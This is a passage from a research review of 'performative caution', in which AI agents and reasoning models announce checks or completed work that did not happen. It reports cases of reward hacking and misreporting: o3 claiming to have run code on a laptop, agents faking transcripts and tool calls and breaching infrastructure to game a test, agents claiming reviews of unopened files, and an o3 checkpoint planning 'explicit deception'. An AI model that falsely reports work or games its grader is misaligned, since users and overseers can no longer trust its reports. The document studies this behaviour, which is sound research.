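Halstead and Westover make a similar argument about a model that a user has told to reason by a particular procedure. A reward model that sees only the output can't detect whether the procedure was followed, so, all else being equal, it will give the highest rating to an output that includes a claim to have followed it. But they argue that lying raises the reward only when the procedure would have led to the same result. If the shortcut produces a wrong answer, the model probably loses less reward by admitting uncertainty. In their prime-factoring example, OpenAI's o3-mini lied about its reasoning more when a comment mentioned that the number was prime. By the same logic, an agent gains most from a false claim when it already has good reason to think the table is unused.

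Letting the grader read the log would raise $q$, though agents can tamper with logs. In 2026, OpenAI agents that were trying to game a test hacked the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some of the agents expected the scorer to inspect their transcripts and tried ways to falsify them. An investigation by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts, according to Smyth and colleagues.

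### o3 and its imaginary laptop

The best-known early case is from April 2025, when the research lab Transluce tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3. The model often claimed actions that it hadn't taken. When someone asked how it had timed a piece of code, it answered that it had run the code on a 2021 MacBook Pro outside ChatGPT and copied the numbers over. When asked for a random prime number, it described steps it hadn't taken and then defended its mistakes.

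That August, according to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI blamed graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful. They report that the company responded by training later models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released after the change, still claimed a complete review in 48.4% of the runs in which they had left files unopened.

OpenAI could inspect its own graders, so its diagnosis deserves some weight, but it is weaker evidence than an experiment that changes the grader and retrains the model. The MacBook that o3 mentioned also fits the copying view quite well, since people who publish timings usually name their computer and there is no obvious reason for a grader to score that detail higher. It may be that o3 claimed to have run the code because training rewarded such claims, and described the machine as it did because it was imitating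 what people write.

### Apparent success

In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, describes months of work with two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. They often left large tasks unfinished, reported them as done and played down the problems. He calls this "apparent-success-seeking" and suspects that the main cause is how developers grade hard-to-check tasks during reinforcement learning.

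Two of Greenblatt's examples come close to performative caution. To stop agents from finishing early, his harness let an agent exit only after it wrote a sentence confirming that it had completed the task and the whole checklist. Sometimes the agent wrote the sentence when it wasn't true. Agents also avoided testing their software from end to end and preferred narrow tests that they could be confident would pass. Such a test is a poor check, even though the agent really runs it, because the result can hardly change what the agent does next. Greenblatt guesses that failed tests were correlated with low reward in training.

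The pattern of skipping fits his explanation. Agents mostly skipped the trickier parts of a task, where nobody could see at a glance whether the work was complete. According to the table above, these are the parts where an agent gains most from a false claim. When he asked directly whether an agent had followed all the instructions, it usually admitted at once that it hadn't. This suggests the agent already had this information, although it may have worked out the answer only when he asked.

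Greenblatt attributes most of the behavior to a mix of learned heuristics and "subconscious" drives, and doesn't think the models were consciously plotting. He says that he uses agents for unusually hard, long and autonomous tasks, and that he often can't tell misalignment from a lack of ability. He observed how the agents behaved but inferred the link to their training. He estimated a chance of about 70% that this behavior would be greatly reduced within a year.

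### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested one part of this account in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behavior depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Ordinary tests can't measure it, because a model that serves its developer and a model that serves its grader act alike whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants.

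The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore made the two disagree. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers in which the grader prefers some feature $f$ of the output and another party, such as the developer, prefers its opposite. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. The documents described only what each party wanted, never how AI models behave, so the copies had no behavior to imitate. Both copies then did the same tasks. If $R$ is the rate at which the feature appears, $G$ the grader and $D$ the other party, the measure is

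$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

This is a subtraction like state sensitivity, but it uses a belief about the grader instead of the state of the system. It includes the opposing party because a model that learns only what the grader likes might assume that users like it too.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a reinforcement learning run for o3 that included no safety training. In 14 coding tests of harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks, later checkpoints followed the grader's preference over another party's more often on average. Their choices changed much less when the conflict was between other parties, such as users and the developer.

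They also tested a more consequential choice, in which an agent has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain editing tool and then finds that it needs the tool to finish the task. The early checkpoint broke its promise in 40% of runs when the documents had taught it that the grader rewards finishing the task, and in 24% when they had taught it that the grader rewards honesty. The late checkpoint's figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The 87% was close to the late checkpoint's rate before it had seen any of the documents. A test in which the agent could falsify regulatory reports gave a similar pattern.

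The method also picked out models whose training by Redwood Research had taught them to cheat on coding tests. On one style choice, the average gap in the grader's favor rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, and from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model.

This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model's honesty depend on what it thinks the grader wants. The evidence comes from one training run and mostly short tasks, and Højmark and colleagues did not measure whether agents inspected anything before acting. Some of the behavior was also more deliberate than performative caution needs to be. In one transcript, the late checkpoint planned to make the promise and break it, and labeled the plan "explicit deception". OpenAI had published similar model reasoning in March 2026, including the remark "we only care about grade for this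 conversation".

### Suppressing awareness of the grader

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with different safeguards, reports the experiments most directly relevant to markers of care. During training, the model sometimes seemed aware of how a grader would score it. Anthropic's researchers investigated this in coding environments, using another version of the model whose differences from the released one could affect the results.

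The researchers first divided the environments by how easily a model could exploit a model-based grader for extra reward. From each session, they took 50 random tokens that the model had written and used a natural language autoencoder to translate the model's internal activations at those points into descriptions in words. A first pass picked out descriptions that suggested awareness of a grader. A Claude model then read these alongside a summary of the session and some of the surrounding text, and judged whether the model being studied was aware of a grader without mentioning it. It classified the awareness as "nominal" if the model being studied only registered that a grader existed, and "exploitative" if that model considered how the grader would interpret its actions.

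Most of the awareness was nominal rather than exploitative. Both kinds were more common in the high-risk environments, and the exploitative kind hardly occurred anywhere else. Because the autoencoder's output can contain fabrications, the researchers compared its findings with a simpler measure. They recorded the model's activations for the phrase "The Assistant is writing code:" and for longer versions that mentioned training or grading, and treated the difference as a direction inside the model. Activations from sessions the autoencoder had flagged aligned more closely with this direction than those from other sessions in the same environments.

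During training, both kinds of awareness increased in the high-risk environments, nominal awareness more than exploitative awareness. A separate monitor that searched the model's written reasoning for references to nonexistent guidelines also raised more flags over time. But it caught far fewer sessions than the autoencoder did, so reading the model's reasoning would have missed most of the awareness.

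The researchers then suppressed the awareness by steering, which means changing the activations while the model runs. They pushed them away from a direction associated with grading, gently enough that the quality of the output barely suffered. They tried three such directions, plus a control direction taken from two sentences about a train. In the high-risk environments, suppression reduced three habits in the text that the model wrote for users:

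- flagging minor decisions as judgment calls
- "virtue signaling" about its own conduct
- declaring that it had followed the user's instructions

The model's reward for behavior in these environments also fell. The researchers did not quantify changes to the code, but they found that steering mainly affected presentation, not the overall content or implementation of the solutions.

If a model stops declaring that it followed the instructions while its code stays much the same, then following the instructions was not enough to produce the declaration, and something tied to the grader helped. The experiment therefore shows that expecting a grader can lead a model to show signs of care. Anthropic doesn't report checking the declarations against the work, however, so they may still have been true.

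One session elsewhere in the system card comes closer to that. A coding agent found the finished reference solution in the project's Git history and used it, which the task did not forbid. Its final report mentioned neither the solution nor the history. Where the agent justified its choice, the autoencoder's description referred to reasoning that had to look like good engineering practice. This is a single case, and the autoencoder's descriptions are sometimes fabricated.

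In transcripts from deployment inside Anthropic, the model showed little awareness of graders. The researchers also rewrote some training prompts with more realistic requests and parts of a deployment harness. The three habits became less common and the reward fell, but awareness of the grader dropped only modestly, so other features of the training prompts must also encourage these habits.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the o3 experiments, describes Anthropic's results as evidence of grader awareness, not a direct measurement of reward-seeking. Anthropic considers the effects mostly superficial and sees no cause for concern about the model's alignment. But a user deciding whether to trust a piece of work often has little to go on except sentences like these.

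### Gaming the grader or learning the wrong goal

Smyth and colleagues found that agents often claimed to have reviewed files they had never opened, and suggested two ways training could lead to this. One is specification gaming, in which the agent satisfies the signal for success without achieving what the signal is meant to measure. A grader that can't tell a completed review from a convincing account of one will reward the account. It may even penalize an honest report that some files remain unread, in which case training discourages disclosure.

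The other is goal misgeneralization, in which the agent learns the wrong goal even though all the rewards were correct. Suppose the training tasks were so easy that the agent always did the work it reported. An agent that had learned to do the work would have behaved the same as one that had learned to report it as done, and both would have earned the same reward. They would behave differently only in deployment, on a task where the work is long but the report is still short. Højmark and colleagues mention a well-known example from a video game, where an agent earned its reward by collecting a coin that was always at the right end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin.

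Goal misgeneralization is very close to causal confusion. In these training runs, the claim of having checked and the check itself appear together, like the brake light and the pedestrian, so an agent can learn to pursue either. The main difference is that the agent has learned the wrong goal, whereas the driving network has learned the wrong cue for when to act. An agent with the wrong goal might find new ways to produce a convincing report. There would be no reason to expect this from a clone that had only learned a bad cue.

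The two readings also call for different remedies. A grader that reliably compared the report with the log would stop specification gaming from being rewarded. It would do nothing about goal misgeneralization if the agents' reports still always matched their actions in training, because both agents would get the same score. Only tasks in which reports and actions differed could distinguish the agents, just as only the 20 stopped runs could distinguish the two models in the thousand deletions. Smyth and colleagues did not test which reading is right.

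### Predictions that separate copying from reward

Copying and reward lead to different expectations about when empty markers should appear.

| Question | If copying is the main cause | If reward is the main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Are markers already empty after fine-tuning alone? | Often | Rarely |
| Do empty markers become more common during reinforcement learning? | Not much | Yes, especially where the grader can't see the check |
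| Do they become rarer when the model doesn't expect grading? | No | Yes |

Researchers have partly tested the prediction about fine-tuning, and the results favor copying as the explanation. The *GAMMA* team's log writer recorded button presses that hadn't happened, and the model that Liu and colleagues trained to restate its task then acted against its own restatement. Neither result completely rules out reward, because GPT-5.4 wrote the restatements that Liu and colleagues used, and a teacher model that has been through reinforcement learning can pass on habits it learned from reward. A clean test would need human demonstrations and a student model that had never been through reinforcement learning.

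The evidence on whether empty checks become more common during reinforcement learning is indirect. Højmark and colleagues found that dependence on the grader grew, and Anthropic found that awareness of the grader grew, but neither tracked empty checks from one checkpoint to the next. Reinforcement learning may also teach an agent to run more real checks, so counting phrases such as "let me check" would not be enough. Researchers would have to measure, at several points in training, how often an announced check has no tool call behind it, or how state sensitivity changes. They could also train copies of one model on the same tasks with two graders, one given only the final report and the other given the log as well. If reward is the main cause, false claims should increase mostly under the grader given only the report.

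Anthropic's steering experiment is the most direct test of whether markers depend on expecting a grader, and its result favors reward as the cause. If the model had merely copied a phrase, the phrase should not become rarer when researchers suppress the model's awareness of grading. The experiment with rewritten prompts is less able to distinguish reward from copying, since a copied habit might also weaken when the prompt no longer resembles the training data. Neither experiment separated markers backed by a working check from empty ones, so the prediction about empty markers remains untested.

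## The view that the outward form of care brings the substance with it

The third, more hopeful view is that "let me check" is usually the start of a real check, and that teaching a model to write it is a sensible way to begin teaching it to check. If copying or reward explains performative caution, the phrase is instead an easy substitute for a check.

The first of the view's two claims is that writing "let me check" should make a language model more likely to check, because in most of the text it learned from, people who wrote those words went on to check. Ortega and colleagues blamed the same tendency for a deletion that followed a false "verified", but here it would lead the model to run a query after announcing a check.

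The second claim is that training can teach the form first and the substance later. Reinforcement learning strengthens only what a model already does from time to time, so a model that never attempts a check can't be rewarded for a good one. Once a model has picked up the form, it will attempt checks, many of them poor, and later training can strengthen the ones that work.

Both claims are consistent with run B happening, but they imply that it should be uncommon and that training should make it rarer. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics, where researchers can grade answers automatically and edit a model's reasoning line by line.

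### Learning from damaged examples

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, deliberately damaged training examples and measured what a model still learned from them. They started with 4,618 solutions to mathematics problems that all reached the right answer. A model that reasons at length had written them, with false starts, checks and corrections. The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on these solutions and separately on each damaged version. For one version, they used a similar number of solutions that ended in a wrong answer.

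The accuracies below are averages over four mathematics benchmarks. Intact examples raised accuracy by 9.6 points, and the last column gives the share of that gain that remained when the examples were damaged.

| Training examples | Average accuracy | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 56.7% | |
| Intact | 66.3% | 100% |
| Every final answer wrong | 63.1% | 67% |
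| All keywords such as "wait" removed | 63.0% | 66% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% | 55% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% | None |
| 67% of steps shuffled | 57.2% | 5% |
| 67% of steps deleted | 53.5% | None |

Li, Cao and colleagues conclude that the structure of the reasoning matters and the content of each step hardly does. This slightly overstates their results, since wrong answers and missing keywords each removed about a third of the gain. The benchmarks are also noisy enough that gaps of three or four points may mean little. For example, removing a fifth of the keywords lowered the score more than removing half of them (62.3% against 65.9%). But shuffling or deleting steps did enough additional harm that the difference is worth taking seriously. A model can learn to reason better from examples full of errors such as "1+1=3", presumably because it can already add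 and needs to learn only how attempts, checks and corrections follow one another.

The experiment supports the hopeful view well if form means the order in which steps respond to each other, but counts against it if form means the words. Models learned most of the improvement without the keywords. When the team deleted 67% of the steps from the demonstrations, the fine-tuned model used the keywords 45 times as often as the original model and wrote nine times as much, yet solved fewer problems. This is close to performative caution, and it came from training on demonstrations whose steps no longer followed from one another.

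The objection that pretraining fills in what demonstrations leave out holds when 30% of the digits were intact. In the row with every digit replaced, however, fine-tuning almost wiped out an ability that the model had before.

### Form first, practice later

The best support for the claim about the order of training comes from Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*. They trained two small models on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can reach 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The two models started at a similar level, but after the same reinforcement learning, Qwen-2.5-3B solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama-3.2-3B about 30%.

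The team noticed that Qwen checked its results and abandoned failing attempts even before this training, and that Llama rarely did. So they fine-tuned Llama on example solutions written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that showed these habits, then repeated the reinforcement learning. Llama now matched Qwen. It did equally well when every example solution was wrong, as long as the solutions showed the habits. With two control versions of the examples, one with an empty chain of reasoning and one padded with placeholder tokens, Llama stayed at about 30% to 35%.

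This is what the hopeful view predicts. The examples didn't teach Llama the right answers, but they got it to check its work and backtrack, and reinforcement learning then strengthened those habits. Later in its own training, Qwen stopped writing remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" but kept checking one combination after another until it found the answer.

Two features of the experiment limit what we can conclude from it about agents. First, a program can check whether the numbers in Countdown reach the target, so an empty check gets no reward. If the grader read only the agent's report, training could strengthen empty checks instead. Second, the placeholder tokens used as controls contain no markers of care, so the team never tested examples in which someone writes "let me verify this" and then verifies nothing. The wrong solutions that worked so well still contained the requested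 habits.

### What a model can do before it learns to reason

A related argument is that the substance is already in the model from the start. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, compared base models, which have had only general pretraining, with versions trained to reason at length. They sorted each reasoning model's sentences into 5 to 15 kinds, such as verifying a result or setting a subgoal. For each kind, they found a direction in the base model's activations (the numbers it computes internally for each token) that pushed the model towards that kind of step.

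They then built a hybrid in which the base model wrote the text. Whenever the reasoning model would have chosen a different next token, the hybrid picked the kind of step the reasoning model was about to take and steered the base model towards it, without changing any weights. For four models trained by reinforcement learning, the hybrids recovered about 76% of the accuracy gap on average while steering only about 5% to 12% of the tokens. On a set of school mathematics problems, the largest base model's accuracy rose from 69.5% to 95.5%, close to the reasoning model's 97.2%. Steering towards a randomly chosen kind of step recovered much less, so the timing and choice of steps mattered.

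If the same holds for checking, an agent that announces empty checks may need to learn only when to carry one out. But for four models that had learned to reason from another model's demonstrations, the hybrids recovered only 11% of the gap. Venhoff and colleagues think that demonstrations teach ways of reasoning that the base model lacks, though they allow that their steering directions may have been worse for these models. Either way, the claim that training teaches only "when" has little support for models fine-tuned on demonstrations, which are the models the copying view is about.

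### Pointing at the signal

People also use outward forms to make work more careful. Japanese train drivers point at a signal and say aloud what it shows, a practice called pointing-and-calling. In 1994 Japan's Railway Technical Research Institute tested it by having people press the correct button. They pressed the wrong one 2.38% of the time when they did neither and 0.38% when they did both, a drop of about 84%. The error rate was 1.0% when they only called and 0.75% when they only pointed.

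The experiment measured a simple laboratory task, with people who had been told to perform the gestures for the test. It doesn't show what happens after ten years on the same line, when a driver may point and call out "clear" from habit. The 84% figure also doesn't apply to accidents, which depend on much more than pressing the right button.

Pointing at a signal and calling its color also requires the driver to find the signal and look at it, whereas an agent can write "let me check" without opening anything. A closer equivalent would be an agent that had to name the reports its query returned before deleting the table, although it could still invent them.

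### Adding the words

Researchers can directly test the claim that the words make a check more likely by adding them to a model's reasoning and seeing whether it catches more mistakes. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested four open models on seven reasoning benchmarks. After each model had finished, they added "Wait, let me verify each step" and let it continue. Average accuracy rose by 20.0 percentage points for Qwen 3.5 9B, 9.6 for a 32-billion-parameter model trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, 3.2 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.7 for Gemma 3 27B.

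The results behind the averages vary widely. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Llama went from 0% to 40% and Qwen from 10% to 62.5%. On a test of symbolic logic, Llama fell from 87.5% to 65%. Each result comes from only 40 questions. The biggest gains also call for some caution because guessing among GPQA-Diamond's four options would score 25%. A model at 0% was probably failing to give a usable answer, and a second pass may have helped it finish rather than find an error. Still, the sentence changed what some models did next, so it was not purely decorative.

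### Three ways to see whether a written step matters

When a model writes such a sentence by itself, nobody can tell from the text whether the check affected the answer. Researchers use three methods to find out.

One method is to read the model's current answer from its activations, usually by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts the final answer from the activations at some point in the reasoning. A simpler version, the logit lens, applies the model's own output layer to activations from earlier layers, which shows the token the model would favor if it stopped computing there. Another method is to cut the reasoning off partway and make the model answer at once. If it gives the same answer as it does after its full reasoning, it didn't need the remaining steps to reach that answer.

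Both of these methods show when an answer forms. The remaining one tests a particular step. Researchers change a number in that step, keep the rest of the text the same, and measure whether the model's answer or confidence changes.

### Easy questions and hard ones

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, used the first two methods on the large open models DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. For comparison, they gave the same partial reasoning to a third model and asked whether the text had reached an answer yet. They call reasoning performative when a probe can predict the answer long before a reader can, because the model is then writing as though it were undecided when it isn't.

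They compared MMLU, a broad exam that mostly tests recall, with the harder GPQA-Diamond. On MMLU the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the first step, while the reader caught up only later. On GPQA-Diamond all three started near chance and improved together. The team also measured how quickly the probe's and the reader's accuracy rose during the reasoning, and took the difference between the two rates. A difference near 0 means that the text reveals the answer about as fast as the model works it out. For DeepSeek-R1 the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS the two figures were closer, at 0.435 and 0.227.

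One MMLU question was about the meaning of the term "New World Order". Before the reasoning began, the probe predicted DeepSeek-R1's answer with more than 90% confidence. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence stayed the same. Another question was about the output of a line of Python 3. The model initially favoured the answer for Python 2. At step 38, its reasoning identified the difference between the versions, and its answer changed in the text and in its activations at about the same time.

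The markers closest to "let me check" are the moments when a model reconsiders, backtracks or has a sudden realization. The abstract of *Reasoning Theater* says these occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief, but the measured difference is smaller than that suggests. In responses where the probe was confident throughout, 2.0% of steps were such moments, against 4.5% in the others. The markers are therefore some evidence that a model is unsure, but a model that is sure still produces them nearly half as often. Their timing was also inconsistent. On MMLU, DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered about twice as often soon after a shift in the probe's prediction as at other times, but this pattern disappeared on GPQA-Diamond, and for GPT-OSS the words tended to come before the shift.

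That last result is weak evidence for the hopeful view. It is what one would expect if writing "wait" sometimes led to a change of mind, but Boppana and colleagues found that the results depended heavily on how they defined a shift and how many steps they looked ahead.

### Late steps that never changed the answer

Li, Yang and colleagues looked at the steps that models write after they appear to have settled on an answer. They used the logit lens on nine open models and counted a model as committed when the probability of the correct answer passed 30%. Across 1,704 late steps from 314 problems, the committed answer never changed, and on 90.1% of the steps its probability moved by less than 0.001. They argue that if these steps were real verification, at least some should have led to a revision.

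That argument is weaker than it looks. A step was included only if it changed the probability by less than 0.02, so the method had already excluded any step that changed the model's answer. The logit lens was also tracking the correct answer. In these 314 cases the model already favoured that answer, so a good check should not have changed it.

Their interventions are better evidence. In 1,733 problems, they replaced the text of one late step with text from a different problem. Final accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from no change, whereas the same replacement at a randomly chosen step lowered it by 2.1 points. The models seem to have made little use of the text in those late steps.

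In another test, Li, Yang and colleagues cut the reasoning off at a late step and made the model answer. On a benchmark of short logic puzzles, accuracy was 8.0 points higher than when they cut it a step or two away from that point. There was no clear difference on competition mathematics or GPQA-Diamond. They think the late steps were padding on the simpler tasks, while on the harder ones the model was sometimes still working out the answer.

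The ProsQA benchmark also raises a doubt about what the logit lens detects. It asks a model to follow a chain of links between made-up categories. Models were almost always wrong when they had to answer immediately, but were right more than 94% of the time with written reasoning. Yet the logit lens often showed commitment to an answer near the start. In one case the probability of the correct answer was above 0.8 from the first step, and more than 30 steps followed. If the models already had a finished answer by then, it is hard to see why they did so much worse without the reasoning. Either they did most of the reasoning in the first step, or the answer's token can have a high probability before the model has solved the problem.

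### Checks that a model writes and ignores

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, measured the effect of individual reasoning steps by altering them. They shifted the numbers in a step by up to 3 in either direction, or removed the step if it had no numbers, then made the model answer immediately. They did this twice, once with the earlier reasoning intact and once with its numbers changed too. They included the second version because a step can look useless when an earlier line already contains the same information.

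Write $p$ for the model's confidence in its original final answer. The true-thinking score of a step is the average size of the two changes:

$$\text{TTS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\big|p_{\text{intact}}(\text{step}) - p_{\text{intact}}(\text{changed step})\big| + \big|p_{\text{altered}}(\text{step}) - p_{\text{altered}}(\text{changed step})\big|\Big)$$

The subscripts show whether the earlier reasoning was intact or altered. For example, if changing a step lowers the model's confidence from 0.90 to 0.88 when the earlier reasoning is intact, and from 0.40 to 0.30 when it is altered, the score is (0.02 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.06. Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if it scores 0.005 or less.

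On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were decorative, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6, which has around a trillion parameters, and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Most of these steps were calculations, but some were self-checks. In one, a model had calculated the side of an octagon as about 4.142 inches and rounded it to 4.14. It then wrote "Wait, but let me compute", repeated the calculation with more decimal places, and got 4.14 again. Every step of that check scored below 0.005.

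A low score doesn't prove the model ignored the step. If someone changes a digit in a check and the model detects the error, it may correctly keep its answer, and the score will be the same as if it had ignored the step. The method also has the model answer immediately after the step, so it misses any effect the step would have had on later reasoning. Zhao and colleagues describe the score as a probe that doesn't capture every causal route.

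A sharper test puts a correct check after faulty work. The team changed the numbers in the earlier reasoning and left the self-check alone, so that a model that relied on the check could recover. Sometimes the model did recover, but at other times it gave the wrong answer that followed from the altered numbers, despite the correct check.

The researchers then took a set of such failures and adjusted the model's activations while it processed the check, in a direction that separates high-scoring steps from low-scoring ones. At best, this fixed about 51% of them. That gives the hopeful view some support, because in roughly half of these cases the model had written the check and was able to use it, but lacked some internal process that connects a written check to the answer. However, a reader could not tell from the text which checks were connected.

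### When a check only confirms

Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Verification Dilemma*, measured how often self-checks find anything. They used GPT-5 to label the steps that four open models wrote on mathematics benchmarks, and found that often a third or more were reflections on the model's own reasoning. For Qwen3-8B, 40% to 58% of these reflections were rechecks of an earlier result, and the share was larger on the easier benchmarks. About 85% to 95% of rechecks confirmed the earlier result.

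Those rechecks were real checks, even though 98% of the queries in the thousand deletions only confirmed that the table was unused. The demonstrator would have stopped if a query had shown that the table was in use.

The share of checks that correct something is the product of two quantities:

$$\text{corrective share} = e \times d$$

Here $e$ is how often there is an error, and $d$ is how often the check finds an error that is there. If 10% of checks correct something, the model may be wrong 10% of the time and catch every error, or it may be wrong half the time and miss four errors out of five. The labels don't show which is true. Even the product of $e$ and $d$ is uncertain, since about 30% of rechecks were labeled necessary in a separate collection of 10,000 rechecks that Long and colleagues assembled from older competition problems.

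Removing the checks is more informative. The team trained a classifier to spot the beginning of a recheck, and each time it did, they inserted a sentence stating that the result needed no further checking. This shortened the reasoning of three models by 11% to 13%. It also lowered their average accuracy by 1.4, 1.7 and 2.5 percentage points, which means 7% to 10% more wrong answers. Some of the loss may come from the inserted sentence, because it presents results as reliable when they could be wrong. But if all the rechecks had been for show, removing them should have had very little effect on accuracy.

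The team also tried suppressing a recheck only when more than 80% of the most similar past rechecks had been unnecessary. Average accuracy then rose by about half a point for two of the models and fell by 0.9 points for the third, and the reasoning was still 8% to 9% shorter. Many of the checks were therefore unnecessary, but a minority were needed, and a fairly crude comparison with past cases could identify which were which better than the models did.

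### Why a database differs from a sum

Together, the studies of reasoning suggest that models often write out checks they don't need, usually on questions they can already answer, and rely more on their written steps when the problem is hard. That would be fairly good news if it held for agents, but there is a reason to doubt that it does.

A mathematics problem contains all the information needed to solve it. A check uses the same information, and the model may already have done the equivalent work internally before writing anything. If it commits to an answer early and then writes a page of verification, the page may be redundant and the answer still well founded. But a model asked to delete a table cannot work out from the request whether a billing report reads that table. It has to run the query. If 2% of such tables are in use, an agent that has seen only the request can be at most 98%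 sure that the table is unused, however long it reasons. After the query, it can be nearly certain either way.

This difference weakens the evidence on both sides. The late steps that didn't change an answer in mathematics are weak evidence that agents ignore their tools, because those steps, unlike a list of dependencies, gave the model no new information. The evidence for the hopeful view is just as weak when applied to agents. The model that Li, Cao and colleagues trained on corrupted digits could supply the right arithmetic from its own knowledge. An agent that has learned the form of a check from damaged sessions can't supply the contents of a database that way, and will invent them if it tries.

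It is also unclear whether a routine deletion is more like an easy question or a hard one. It resembles a hard question in that the agent can't know the answer without looking, and the models made more use of their steps on hard questions. But a guess of "unused" would be right 98% of the time, and an agent that has seen hundreds of clear results may settle on deletion before the query returns, much as DeepSeek-R1 settled on the meaning of "New World Order" before it began to recall it. Reasoning benchmarks can't show which comparison is right, because none lets a researcher keep the question the same and change the answer.

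## Whether agents act on what their checks find

Researchers testing an agent can change one record in the system, keep the request the same and see whether the agent still acts, which they can't do with a mathematics problem. The three views predict different results. An agent that had copied only the routine of looking and then acting would act whatever the record showed. One trained with a grader that checks only reports would tend to skip the lookup. If going through the steps of careful work usually leads to real care, an agent that looks should also stop when it finds a problem.

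### What agents establish before they act

Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) come closest to a direct test in *From Evidence to Action*. Their benchmark has 656 cases in six fields, including customer refunds, server maintenance and healthcare. The agent only judges a proposed action in 86 cases, and works through tools in the other 570. They ran five models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, GLM-5.2, Qwen3.8-Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash), each in two harnesses, one associated with its own model family and one shared by all five. Each of the ten pairs of model and harness attempted every case three times.

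Every case has a hidden list of facts that the agent must establish before it acts. A program called the Evidence Ledger records each fact that the agent's lookups return, along with its source and the thing it describes. If an agent has to refund charge C2 but looks up charge C1, it has not established the amount of C2, even if the two amounts match. A second program compares the ledger with the list at each consequential action. It does not use the model's reasoning, so an agent gets no credit for announcing a check. Human reviewers independently judged 300 of these actions and disagreed with the program on five.

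In 131 cases, the agent should take a single action after justifying it. Among episodes where an agent attempted an action, it did so before the evidence was complete in 37.0% to 66.9%, depending on the model and harness. In another 175 cases, the agent should investigate and take no action. Agents stopped before finishing the required investigation in 21.7% to 62.9% of these episodes.

The first range may be less bad than it sounds, because a typical single-action case needs six lookups and missing even one counts as acting early. An agent with a just under 93% chance of making each lookup, independently of the others, would act early 37% of the time. At 83%, it would do so about 67% of the time. The results therefore fit agents that do most of their checks. Even so, a single missed check matters if it is the one that would have found the billing report.

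In the cases that call for no action, the agents seldom did anything harmful. Excluding successes and early stops leaves between 1.7% and 18.3% of episodes, which include wrong explanations for stopping as well as forbidden actions. So the agents usually held back when they should have, often without establishing why. Some of this restraint may have come from the request rather than the lookups. One case, for example, involves a backdated refund with no proof of cancellation.

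Lin and colleagues also report that in nine of the ten pairs, agents that acted after completing the investigation succeeded at least 93% of the time. But the evidence in those cases favored acting, so Run C's agent, which queries the database and ignores the result, could also do well if it took the right target and amount from its lookups. Testing whether agents act on unfavorable findings requires cases where the evidence weighs against acting.

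### Removing and changing records

Lin and colleagues ran three models (DeepSeek, GLM and Qwen), each in its own family's harness, on 43 of the single-action cases. In one condition they made a decisive record unavailable. They then tested whether additions to that condition, such as a warning, made the agents more careful. The figures below are the numbers of episodes in which the agent acted, out of 43 unless marked otherwise.

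| Condition | DeepSeek | GLM | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| All records available | 41 of 42 | 36 | 42 |
| Decisive record withheld | 23 | 20 | 23 |
| Withheld, and the agent receives the relevant tool responses | 18 | 14 | 13 |
| Withheld, and the requester vouches for the record | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| Withheld, and the task is urgent | 18 | 18 | 23 of 42 |
| Withheld, with a warning that missing evidence does not imply safety | 21 | 20 | 21 |

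Withholding the record lowered the rate of action by 37.2 to 45.2 percentage points, but the agents still acted in 46.5% to 53.5% of episodes. Twenty-two of the cases also had a version in which a record contradicted something the action required, and there the rate of action fell by 54.5 to 70.0 points.

That second test comes close to measuring state sensitivity. The three agents scored roughly 0.55 to 0.70 on these cases, compared with 0 for run B and 0.95 for run A.

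A middling score can arise in two ways. Let $a$ be the probability that the agent acts when the state is safe, $f$ the probability that it finds the problem when there is one, and $h$ the probability that it stops once it has found it. If the agent otherwise behaves as it would in a safe state, then

$$S = a - a(1 - fh) = a f h$$

With $a = 0.98$ and $S = 0.70$, the product $fh$ is about 0.71. An agent would get this score if it always found the problem but acted on it only 71% of the time, which would mean its checks are partly for show. An agent would also get this score if it found the problem 71% of the time and always stopped when it did, which would mean its checks are not thorough enough.

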